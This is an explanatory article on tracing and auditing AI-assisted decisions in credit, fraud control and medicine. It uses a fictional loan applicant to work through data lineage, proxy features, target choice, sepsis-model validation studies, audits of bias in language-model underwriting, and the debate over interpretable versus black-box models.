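# Tracing and auditing how AI systems reach decisions in lending, finance and health care

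## What lies between an application and a decision

Lenders, payment companies, insurers and hospitals use statistical models and other forms of artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which payments to hold and what care to recommend or pay for. Tracing such a decision means reconstructing how the system got from a person's data to the result. Auditing it means checking the decision, or the system behind it, against a standard such as a statute or a bank's own policy. Interest in both usually begins when a result hurts someone. A refused borrower wants to know whether there was a mistake, and a regulator wants to know whether the same mistake affected thousands of others.

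The problem predates the current wave of AI. American lenders began using software to assess loan applications decades ago, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit drew up in discussions with Citibank, JP Morgan Chase and other banks. Machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote, was used early in fraud detection but has spread more slowly in credit.

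A model's output is usually only part of a decision. The *decision path* is everything that happens from receiving a person's data to reaching a decision, including data preparation, models, fixed rules and human review. FinRegLab warns lenders that testing a scoring model in isolation will miss cases where another part of the process limits or overrides it.

### One application, step by step

Joan Pruitt, a fictional applicant, asks an online lender for $8,100 to pay off her credit cards. The lender's model estimates an 18 percent chance that she will default. This is above the lender's cutoff of 12 percent, so the lender turns her down.

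The path starts with data collection. Pruitt fills in a form with her income, employer and rent, and the lender buys her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment. If the bureau has included a stranger's unpaid debt by mistake, the decision can be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

Software then turns this material into *features*, the input variables that the model receives. Pruitt's report lists card balances of $8,100 against limits of $10,000, and the feature is the share of her limit in use, 81 percent. People make choices at this stage that the final number doesn't show. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes a credit model built from a public dataset of 150,000 cases. Its developers removed age and number of dependents on ethical grounds before any modelling began, and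 they grouped the number of payments 30 to 59 days late into bins. Two late payments may count the same as three or very differently, depending on where the edge of a bin falls.

The next step is scoring. In *CredWise* (2026), a prototype that lays out a whole path of this kind, the model first produces a raw probability of default. A second step calibrates it, adjusting it so that about 18 in 100 of the people who score 18 percent default. The system then compares the calibrated number with a threshold. Managers set this threshold outside the model, according to how much loss the lender will bear. With a cutoff of 20 percent, Pruitt would have cleared it on the same score. Her refusal therefore depended partly on her finances and partly on how much risk the lender was willing to take.

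Lenders apply policy rules before and after scoring an applicant. Some decline anyone with a recent bankruptcy before running the underwriting model, and FinRegLab notes that the notice to these applicants concentrates on the bankruptcy. Other rules depend on the score. In one of FinRegLab's examples, where higher scores mean lower risk, the lender approves applicants at 700 or above, refuses those below 600 and looks further at everyone in between. Pruitt has no bankruptcy and her income meets the lender's minimum, so no rule stops her application.

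The file goes to an underwriter, an employee who judges applications and may override the system. The screen shows the 18 percent, the cutoff, a few factors and a recommendation to decline. The underwriter agrees. TechTarget, a trade publication, points out that a person in this position may be making the final decision from what the software selected, summarized or ranked, rather than starting from the raw record. The value of the review depends a good deal on whether the underwriter opened Pruitt's credit report or read only the summary.

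Last, the lender sends an *adverse action notice*, which United States law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. The notice gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. Pruitt's notice says her card balances are too high relative to her limits. It does not have to mention the cutoff, the bins or the underwriter.

### The kinds of model

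A *scoring model* is a statistical model that turns features into a number, here a probability of default. The traditional kind, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. It converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), where e is about 2.718. Pruitt's total of −1.52 gives 18 percent, and she would have needed −1.99 or lower to meet the cutoff. Anyone with the weights can redo the sum by hand.

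*Gradient-boosted trees* replace the single sum with a long series of small decision trees. Each tree is a set of if-then splits. For example, a tree might first separate applicants who recently went bankrupt from those who didn't, then split the second group by whether they are using more than half of their credit limit. The first tree predicts badly, so training fits the second to the first one's errors, the third to the errors that remain, and so on, perhaps hundreds of times. The model's output is a weighted sum over all the trees. Lenders like the method because it picks up relationships that a fixed weight cannot express. A late payment, for instance, may be a much weaker warning on a card that someone hardly uses than on one in constant use.

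A *neural network* passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a nonlinear function to it, and outputs one number. These intermediate numbers mix the original features and usually have no everyday name. Fraud teams have used such networks extensively on very large volumes of transactions, and some lenders use them for credit.

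Banks generally train these credit models once on data from past borrowers and leave them fixed until the developers release a new version. This helps anyone tracing a decision, because the same version should give the same score for the same features a month later.

A *language model* is a very large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and it answers by producing one piece after another. It can process a whole loan file written in ordinary prose. FinRegLab wrote in April 2026 that banks did not widely use generative systems like these to underwrite consumer credit, because they doubted they could manage the risks. Instead, the systems have come into use for tasks around the decision. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a language model receives the application and one lending rule at a time, and returns a verdict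 with a justification. Possible verdicts include compliant, non-compliant, missing information and a request for manual review.

Systems like that are often sold as *AI agents*, meaning software that works toward a goal through a series of actions, such as looking up records, applying rules or forwarding a file. In most current products, a language model picks the next action. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) tests an agent on applications for business insurance. The agent extracts the relevant facts, calculates any intermediate quantities, retrieves the matching rule from a guidebook written for the experiment, and then accepts the application, rejects it or refers it to a person. In actual lending, First Internet Bank of Indiana used agents to cut the compliance review of a government-backed small-business loan from 8–10 hours to less than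 one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. Under the framework, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts, because risk depends on the consequences of a failure, how much the bank has handed over to the system and how closely people oversee it. (The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", as United States federal documents have done since an executive order of September 2026. The term does not mean AI that surpasses humans.) Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two forms of oversight.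 A person may approve each output before anyone uses it, as Pruitt's underwriter does, or may monitor the system with the power to step in.

### Three questions about one refusal

If Pruitt complains, the people who investigate may be asking any of three questions, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A *trace* is the record of the steps that ran in one decision, with their inputs, outputs and versions. Pruitt's trace might show that the lender pulled her report at 10:02, that version 7 of the model returned 0.18, that the cutoff was 0.12 and that an underwriter confirmed the refusal at 14:30. From this record alone, the lender could not tell why the model returned 0.18 rather than 0.09, or whether 0.12 was a defensible cutoff.

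An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced a particular output for a particular person. If the lender kept Pruitt's features and the model but lost its logs, an analyst could still work out that her card balances raised the score the most. But no one could tell whether the underwriter looked at the file or the refusal went out automatically. An explanation can also be accurate when the decision is unacceptable. If the model had penalized her for her postcode, an accurate explanation would mention the postcode but wouldn't establish whether the law allows that.

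The purpose of an *audit* is to judge whether the decision was acceptable. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. They treat auditability as separate from explainability, so a system can be auditable even if nobody can explain it. A firm's own staff can carry out an audit, but outsiders trust internal audits less and rarely get to read them. Only an audit by someone who neither built nor runs the system would count for Pruitt. A tester might send the lender her application twice, changing only the address, and get a refusal for her own street and an approval for another. If the standard is that applicants with equal finances should be treated equally, the lender has failed it, and the tester can show this without access to the logs or the model.

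In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on four language models acting as mortgage underwriters. They took real applications that lenders had refused and presented each one twice with the same personal finances. The original version included figures for the applicant's actual neighborhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and the altered version used figures for a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. This gave 8,373 pairs. The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the neighborhood made no difference, a model should refuse only the original about as often as it refuses only the altered version. This was not the case for three of the four models. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B on New York applications from majority-Hispanic neighborhoods, where it refused 54.7 percent of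 the originals and 34.0 percent of the altered versions.

Agarwal and colleagues had every prompt and every answer, and they ran the models so that the same prompt always gave the same output. Their trace was about as good as a trace can be, but it does not explain why the neighborhood mattered. The models' stated reasons did little to explain it either. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the one with the minority neighborhood, although the applicant was the same. This held even for Mistral-7B, whose decisions showed almost no gap between neighborhoods, so an audit that counted only approvals and refusals would have missed the difference in reasons.

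The study is good evidence that an outsider can detect unequal treatment without an explanation for it, but much weaker evidence about what banks' own systems do. The prompts stated the neighborhood's minority share, which a careful lender would leave out, and the four models are small ones that anyone can download. The paired neighborhoods could also differ slightly in relative income, not only in minority share.

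### Three sources of opacity

When one of these questions has no answer, people tend to blame the "black box". The phrase conflates three different obstacles, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016.

One obstacle is secrecy. Pruitt cannot inspect the model because the lender will not show it to her, and the lender may not be able to inspect it fully either. Many smaller banks buy their models, and FinRegLab reports that some vendors routinely give detailed accounts of a model's features and test results, while others disclose far less, citing competition and intellectual property. The bank is answerable to its regulators however much the vendor discloses. In principle, secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a contract or a court order can require disclosure.

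Lack of technical knowledge is another obstacle. If the lender sent Pruitt the complete model, she would have a file of numbers she could not interpret. The same can be true of a loan officer, a judge or a bank examiner. According to FinRegLab, familiarity with machine learning varies widely even among lenders and regulatory staff. Training and hiring an expert both help.

The third obstacle is complexity, which remains even when an expert has access to every file. *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, by de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, observes that even a model's own developers may struggle to explain how it reached a credit decision. With a boosted-tree model, an engineer can list exactly which branches Pruitt's application followed through every tree. But the list will contain hundreds of small splits, many of them on the same few features, and no single split is the reason for the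 18 percent. A lender can restrict the model to a simpler form, or apply a second technique that summarizes what the complex model did. The summary then needs testing too, because it may be wrong about the model.

### How lending, fraud control and medicine differ

Who may be told why a decision was made depends on the field. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant reasons, so it has an ongoing incentive to be able to produce them.

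In fraud control, by contrast, a bank may have to withhold its reasons from the customer. An exact reason for a blocked payment would show a thief what to change next time, and a bank that reports a customer on suspicion of money laundering may be forbidden to tell the customer so. Any explanation goes to investigators and supervisors instead. Banks also refit fraud models more often than credit models, because criminals change their methods, so an investigator reviewing a case months later has more model versions to tell apart.

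In medicine, a professional usually decides how to act on a system's output. Software may flag a possible infection, but a physician decides whether to treat it, after also examining the patient and perhaps having already suspected the infection. A full explanation of the flag would then explain only part of the decision, and possibly none of it.

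## Where the inputs come from and how they are changed

Joan Pruitt's lender gave its model the number 0.81, the share of her card limits in use. The number does not show how old the balances were, whether every card was hers or how the software handled missing entries. If 0.81 is wrong, the model still returns a score that looks like any other. Anyone checking the decision has to retrace the steps that produced the number.

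### From raw records to features

Card issuers usually report to a credit bureau once a month, so a credit report can be out of date. Suppose one issuer raised Pruitt's limit from $2,000 to $5,500, but the bureau still lists the old figure. Her limits total $13,500, and she is using 60 percent of them, not the 81 percent the bureau's figures imply. If the lender's model is a logistic regression with a weight of 2.4 on this feature, the correction lowers her total, z, by 0.21 × 2.4, or about 0.50, from −1.52 to −2.02. Her estimated chance of default drops from 18 percent to 11.7, which is below the 12 percent cutoff, so she would have got the loan.

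The data a credit bureau doesn't collect also matters. If it holds few records of rent payments, renters who avoid credit cards have thin files, and many of them may be recent immigrants. A model that gives people with thin files lower scores would then give many immigrants lower scores, even though it never receives anyone's nationality. A feature that stands in for a protected trait is called a *proxy*.

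The bureau also has to attach each record to the right person. Its software compares names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers, any of which may contain a typing error. A loose matching rule can merge the files of a father and son who share a name and an address. A strict rule can leave some of a person's accounts out of their file, and this may happen more often to people whose names have several spellings because they were transliterated from another alphabet.

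A hospital that buys a model has to match the model's inputs to its own data, because each hospital stores data differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mass General Brigham hospitals set up a model from Epic Systems, a large vendor of medical records software. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff first had to map each of the model's inputs to a local equivalent, and one wrong match could distort every patient's score.

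The same hospitals also had to handle missing data. Where the record gave no method of oxygen delivery, the software filled in "room air", meaning no extra oxygen. That is a sensible guess for most patients, but if a nurse had started oxygen and not yet recorded it, the input would make the patient look healthier than they were. The model treated other missing values as missing. This avoids inventing data, but a missing value can itself be informative. For example, a blood test may be absent because no doctor was worried enough to order it.

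Finally, software calculates the features, and the same name can refer to different calculations. Suppose Pruitt owes $4,900 on a card with a $5,000 limit, $2,700 on one with a $3,000 limit and $500 on one with a $2,000 limit. Her total balance divided by her total limit is 81 percent. The average of the three cards' ratios is 71 percent, and the highest ratio is 98 percent. A lender could reasonably call any of these "credit utilization". If it trained the model on one and later supplied another, scores would be wrong with no error message.

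Derived features can also hide proxies. Where neighborhoods are segregated, an apparently financial measure such as the default rate in an applicant's postcode partly measures race, even after the race column is deleted.

### Scores inside other scores

Lenders often buy a score from a bureau and use it as one feature among many. The lender can then trace a decision back only as far as that score, say 640, and only the bureau can trace it further. The bureau's model may also count card balances. If it does, Pruitt's 81 percent utilization would affect her result twice, once directly and once through the 640. A list that gave "utilization" and "bureau score" as separate factors would then understate how much her balances mattered. The European Union's highest court ruled on bought-in scores in 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA.

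A score bought from a vendor can also change its meaning while keeping its name and scale, as Epic's sepsis model did. Version 1 was a logistic regression. Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The threshold at which it caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient who scored 30 would exceed the threshold at Michigan but not at Emory. According to Epic, 95 organizations were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 were still on version 1. An investigator can therefore learn little from a sepsis score in a medical chart without knowing which version and hospital produced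 it.

### Recording the lineage of one number

*Data lineage*, also called provenance, is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it along the way. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general scheme for such records. It describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a number. An *activity* is a process that uses some entities and generates others. An *agent* is the person, organization or software that bears responsibility. A *derivation* is the link between a new entity and the older one it came from. The scheme is not specific to finance, and Dublin Core, an organization that maintains standards for describing data, lists genomics and journalism among the fields that can extend it.

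For Pruitt's utilization feature, the lineage might look like this:

| Entity | Derived from | Activity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly records for three cards | Issuers' account ledgers | Reporting to the bureau | Card issuers |
| Pruitt's bureau file | Monthly card records | Matching records to a person | Credit bureau |
| Credit report, 10:02 | Bureau file | Answering the lender's request | Credit bureau |
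| Card table: balances $8,100, limits $10,000 | Credit report | Dropping closed accounts, filling gaps | Lender's cleaning software, version 3 |
| Utilization, 0.81 | Card table | Dividing total balance by total limit | Lender's feature software, version 12 |

An investigator can start at the bottom row and work up. The division is right and the card table agrees with the credit report, so the lender's own software is not at fault. Finding the outdated limit requires comparing the issuers' ledgers with the bureau file, and the lender has neither. In practice, the lender's lineage would begin at the third row, and the quickest way to trace the limit further back would be to ask Pruitt for a card statement. All of this depends on the lender having kept the report it received at 10:02, because the bureau's file will have changed since.

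The lender can also use lineage to trace an error forward to the applicants it affected. If it discovers a bug in version 12 of its feature software, it can list every applicant whose utilization figure came from that version and score them again, instead of guessing who was affected.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Even if every input is correct and has a complete lineage, a model can still be wrong because of the outcome its developers trained it to predict. This outcome, called the *target*, also has a source.

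*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

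The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The algorithm did not use race. Its inputs were a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and its target was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to lower trust in the health system.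 People who could not get care had low costs, so the algorithm ranked them as having low needs.

Even an accurate reason for one patient's low score, such as "low spending last year", would probably not have revealed the problem. The team found it because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, along with the patients' later health records. Outside researchers seldom get all of these.

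To confirm the cause, the researchers trained new models in the same way and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's maker then repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one hospital. The maker and the researchers also tried a target that combined health with cost. With this target, the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores was 84 percent lower, and they planned to build the change into a later version. The 2019 figures describe the algorithm as it was at that time.

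### Sepsis as clinicians recorded it

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model also had a problem with its target. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's own tests gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

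In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center, whose data had not been used to develop it. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalizations.

Singh traced the gap to what the model was trained to predict, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that staff had already noticed. In his view, the two groups had defined sepsis differently, and Epic's definition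 was of little use to a doctor. He did not say that Epic had miscalculated.

Version 1 made this worse by counting antibiotics among its predictors. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalizations, also at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also dropped scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Less data is available that early in a stay, which would limit any model's performance, but a result no better than chance suggests that much of the apparent skill came from the clinicians' orders.

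Version 2 is clearly better. Across 227,091 encounters, Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. The evidence on these earlier scores is mixed, however. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues saw the AUC fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Keeping only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures did not cause a similar drop.

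Missing data is still a weakness. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour of care without a complete blood count, so the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 9.8 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1 percent at Michigan, and the AUCs do not measure how well Version 2 works for them.

The target also still depends on what clinicians do. The definition that both 2026 studies used to train or test version 2 counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is recorded as not having it. The model's measured performance also depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues checked the same scores against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

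### Language models and their training data

Suppose Pruitt's lender asks a language model to check her file against its lending rules. The lender can record the lineage of the file and the rules as it would for any other input, but it cannot do this for the text that the model learned from. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 95 publications on the subject in *Tracing the Data Trail*. They explain that training turns text into parameters, the numerical weights inside the model, which do not link back to the documents behind them. Training collections can also be enormous. FineWeb, which is public, holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Major developers keep the origins of their own training data secret.

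With a small credit model, a bank can test the influence of training data directly by removing one group of past borrowers, retraining the model overnight and checking whether Pruitt's score changes. Retraining a large language model for every such question would cost far too much, and a lender that rents the model has no training data to remove. If a developer publishes its training data, an investigator can search it for passages that resemble the model's answer, but a resemblance does not prove that the passage influenced the answer. Hohensinner and colleagues argue that nobody can investigate where a model stores particular knowledge unless both its parameters and its sources are fully disclosed.

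Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, which adds a second layer of unknown sources, much as a score bought from another company does in lending. Mistakes are also harder to undo in a language model than in a credit file. A bureau can delete a stranger's debt from Pruitt's file, and her next score will reflect the correction, but Hohensinner and colleagues found no general method for removing a person's data from a language model after training.

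## Why a scoring model's internal steps do not read as reasons

Suppose every figure in Joan Pruitt's file is correct and her lender gives an analyst full access to its scoring model. The analyst can redo each calculation and get the same 18 percent. The kind of model determines whether those calculations also give Pruitt a reason, meaning something she could understand and dispute.

### A scorecard's points

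The easiest model to read is a *scorecard*, a logistic regression laid out as a table of points. Its developers sort each feature's values into categories, such as "more than 80 percent of card limits in use", and compare how common each category was among past defaulters and other borrowers. If 30 percent of defaulters and 15 percent of the others were in this category, the ratio is 2. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.69, is the category's *weight of evidence*. The regression multiplies the weight by a coefficient that allows for overlap with other features, say 0.63, and adds the result, 0.44, to the total, z. The lender might multiply the result by 100 and list it as 44 points.

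Suppose Pruitt also missed a card payment recently, which adds 55 points. An applicant with neither problem starts at −275, so Pruitt's total is −176. That makes z −1.76 and her estimated risk 14.7 percent. A loan officer would recognize the name of every step, and Pruitt could dispute either item.

A scorecard's main limitation is that it gives everyone in a category the same points. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that 85 percent utilization gets the same points in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent past-due accounts. Lenders can partly correct for this by building separate scorecards for different groups. Zhao and Cochran (2025) used five in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, so high utilization could count for more among people with serious past delinquencies than among people with clean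 records.

### Boosted trees and the five points left over

Gradient-boosted trees can learn such combinations without anyone specifying them. Zhao and Cochran also built a boosted-tree model from credit bureau data. It had 1,414 trees, each up to seven splits deep, so scoring one applicant could take nearly 10,000 comparisons.

Each tree contributes very little. One might add 0.008 to Pruitt's total because her utilization is above 74 percent and she missed a payment in the last four months. The next might add 0.003 because her utilization is above 79 percent and her oldest account is under six years old, and a later one might subtract 0.004. The contributions add up exactly to her total, but reading them one by one doesn't help the analyst find a reason for it.

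A more useful approach is to run the model on altered versions of Pruitt's application. Suppose it gives these four estimates:

| | No recent missed payment | Recent missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilization | 6% | 10% |
| High utilization | 9% | 18% |

High utilization alone raises the risk by 3 percentage points, and a missed payment alone raises it by 4. Both together raise it by 12. The remaining 5 points are an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when both problems are present, so they can't be attributed to either feature alone. Lenders have methods for dividing these points between the two features, but the split comes from the method, because the model contains only the combined effect.

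With a cutoff of 12 percent, the lender would have approved Pruitt with either problem alone. "Your balances are too high" and "you missed a payment" are therefore both true explanations of her refusal.

Even the size of the interaction depends on how the analyst measures it. A scorecard that gave the same 6, 9 and 10 percent would have to give 14.7 percent for both problems, as in the earlier example. So 1.7 of the interaction's 5 percentage points come from the curve of the logistic formula, and the other 3.3 come from what the trees learned. The interaction is about two fifths of the rise in Pruitt's risk when measured in probabilities, but about one fifth when measured in z.

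Deleting a feature to see whether it matters can also mislead. Sudjianto and Burakov describe two features that record the same delinquency. Each adds nothing once the other is known, so removing one at a time would make both seem unimportant, even though the delinquency matters. In a simulation, they also made the effect of credit file age favorable or adverse depending on utilization, a pattern that no single entry in a points table could describe.

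### Concepts spread across a neural network

Each split in a decision tree refers to a named feature, but a neural network's intermediate numbers do not, and developers cannot simply name them afterward. Suppose a network reads chest X-rays. Fluid around the lungs raises the values of units 1 and 2, and an enlarged heart raises those of units 2 and 3. A high value in unit 2 could mean either condition, and a doctor would have to check units 1 and 3 to tell which. In a real network, one concept may be spread over hundreds of units, each of which also helps represent many other concepts, an arrangement called a *distributed representation*.

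In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the concepts mixed together in the internal features of MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild those features from a few items in a much longer list. Because only a few items can be active at once, each tends to represent one concept. By the team's measures, the new items were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's original features.

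This helps, but it doesn't give a reason for a diagnosis. Another AI model proposed the names for the items, so somebody has to check them. A list of concepts found in an X-ray also doesn't show how much each one counted toward the result, and the list can be long. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which applies the technique to a medical model that handles images and text, about 77 of roughly 16,000 items were active for each token.

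### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) responds to problems like these. She argues that where decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterward.

Rudin first argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data are a table of meaningful features. COMPAS, a secret tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offenses were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as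 well as black boxes on the contest data.

Her next premise is that an explanation added afterward cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. A simplified stand-in that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even when the two agree, the stand-in may be using different features. Criminal history is correlated with race, for instance, so a stand-in could use race to imitate a model that uses only criminal history.

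An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that were important to the network's output but don't show how the network used them, so the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same.

Rudin's other two premises concern the people who use the model. Judges need to know what a score leaves out before they can weigh it against other facts, and many may not realize that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain an error.

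She therefore proposes a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The premises are not equally strong. The faithfulness premise works well against stand-in models, but Pruitt's four estimates came from the lender's own model and are exactly right, though limited. The premise about typing errors is an objection to long forms and wouldn't apply to a boosted-tree model with ten inputs. COMPAS is an awkward example because Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it, so the example supports disclosure at least as much as simplicity.

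### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Comparisons published since 2025 give mixed support to the accuracy premise. On accounts that American borrowers opened in 2018 and 2019, Zhao and Cochran found an AUC of 0.865 for logistic regression and 0.883 for boosted trees. In a simulation of a cautious lender, the trees raised approvals from 65.2 to 67.7 percent of applicants while approving fewer people who later defaulted. That gain would matter to many borrowers, but the trees used more inputs than many banks would allow.

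The gap was wider on a public dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers. The figures in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) work out to 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for boosted trees. The paper's own model, a scorecard with a boosted-tree correction, reached 0.776. Some people's results are more readable than others'. In East African data on who has a bank account, rural people fell into the least readable group 18 percentage points more often than urban people.

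Better features can sometimes let a simple model match a more complex one. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.900 for a logistic regression that used customers' day-by-day behavior, against 0.894 for boosted trees and 0.890 for an ordinary logistic regression. The first model's lead over the boosted trees was not statistically significant, and its AUC fell to 0.892 when it used only month-end data.

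*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest credit comparison, covering 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, averaged 0.750. In a separate test on six large datasets, CatBoost scored 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716 when 15 percent of borrowers defaulted. When the team removed defaults until the rate was only 0.25 percent, CatBoost scored 0.683 and logistic regression 0.689.

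TabPFN-3 had the best overall result, at 0.764. It is a neural network that its developers train in advance, largely on artificial tables. A lender supplies its past cases along with the new application, and the network returns a probability without further training. It is harder to interpret than boosted trees because the lender never fits its own model, which an analyst could inspect.

Clinical results are just as varied:

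- For deaths in hospital, *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital* reports 0.916 for boosted trees and 0.904 for logistic regression, a statistically significant difference.
- For dangerous cooling during surgery, the order changed with the patients. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model for preoperative prediction*, logistic regression led by 0.865 to 0.821 in the test set and trailed by 0.838 to 0.870 in the external validation set.
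- For perinatal mental health among Aboriginal women, a readable model came first. *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights* gives it 0.821, against 0.795 for the best black box.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable models on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which model would do best, so a developer has to try several before concluding that none is good enough.

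### Images, text and unreadable inputs

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that neural networks do better when datasets are very large and features are poorly defined. A pixel means almost nothing alone, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so images and text have no obvious list of features to put in a scorecard.

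For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts from the training pictures. One such network identifies a sparrow by matching its head and throat to stored examples. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a doctor using a medical version could see which patch of an X-ray matched, but not whether it matched in shape, brightness or something irrelevant.

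One X-ray network picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which was an irrelevant signal because the word described the equipment and not the patient. Rudin uses the case to argue for readable models but concedes that an explanation added afterward would also have exposed the problem.

A table can have unreadable inputs too. For datasets with more than 99 usable features, Baesens and colleagues compressed the features into at most 99 *principal components*, each a weighted sum of the original columns. A logistic regression on these components still has a short list of coefficients, but telling Pruitt that component 17 was too high would not explain the decision.

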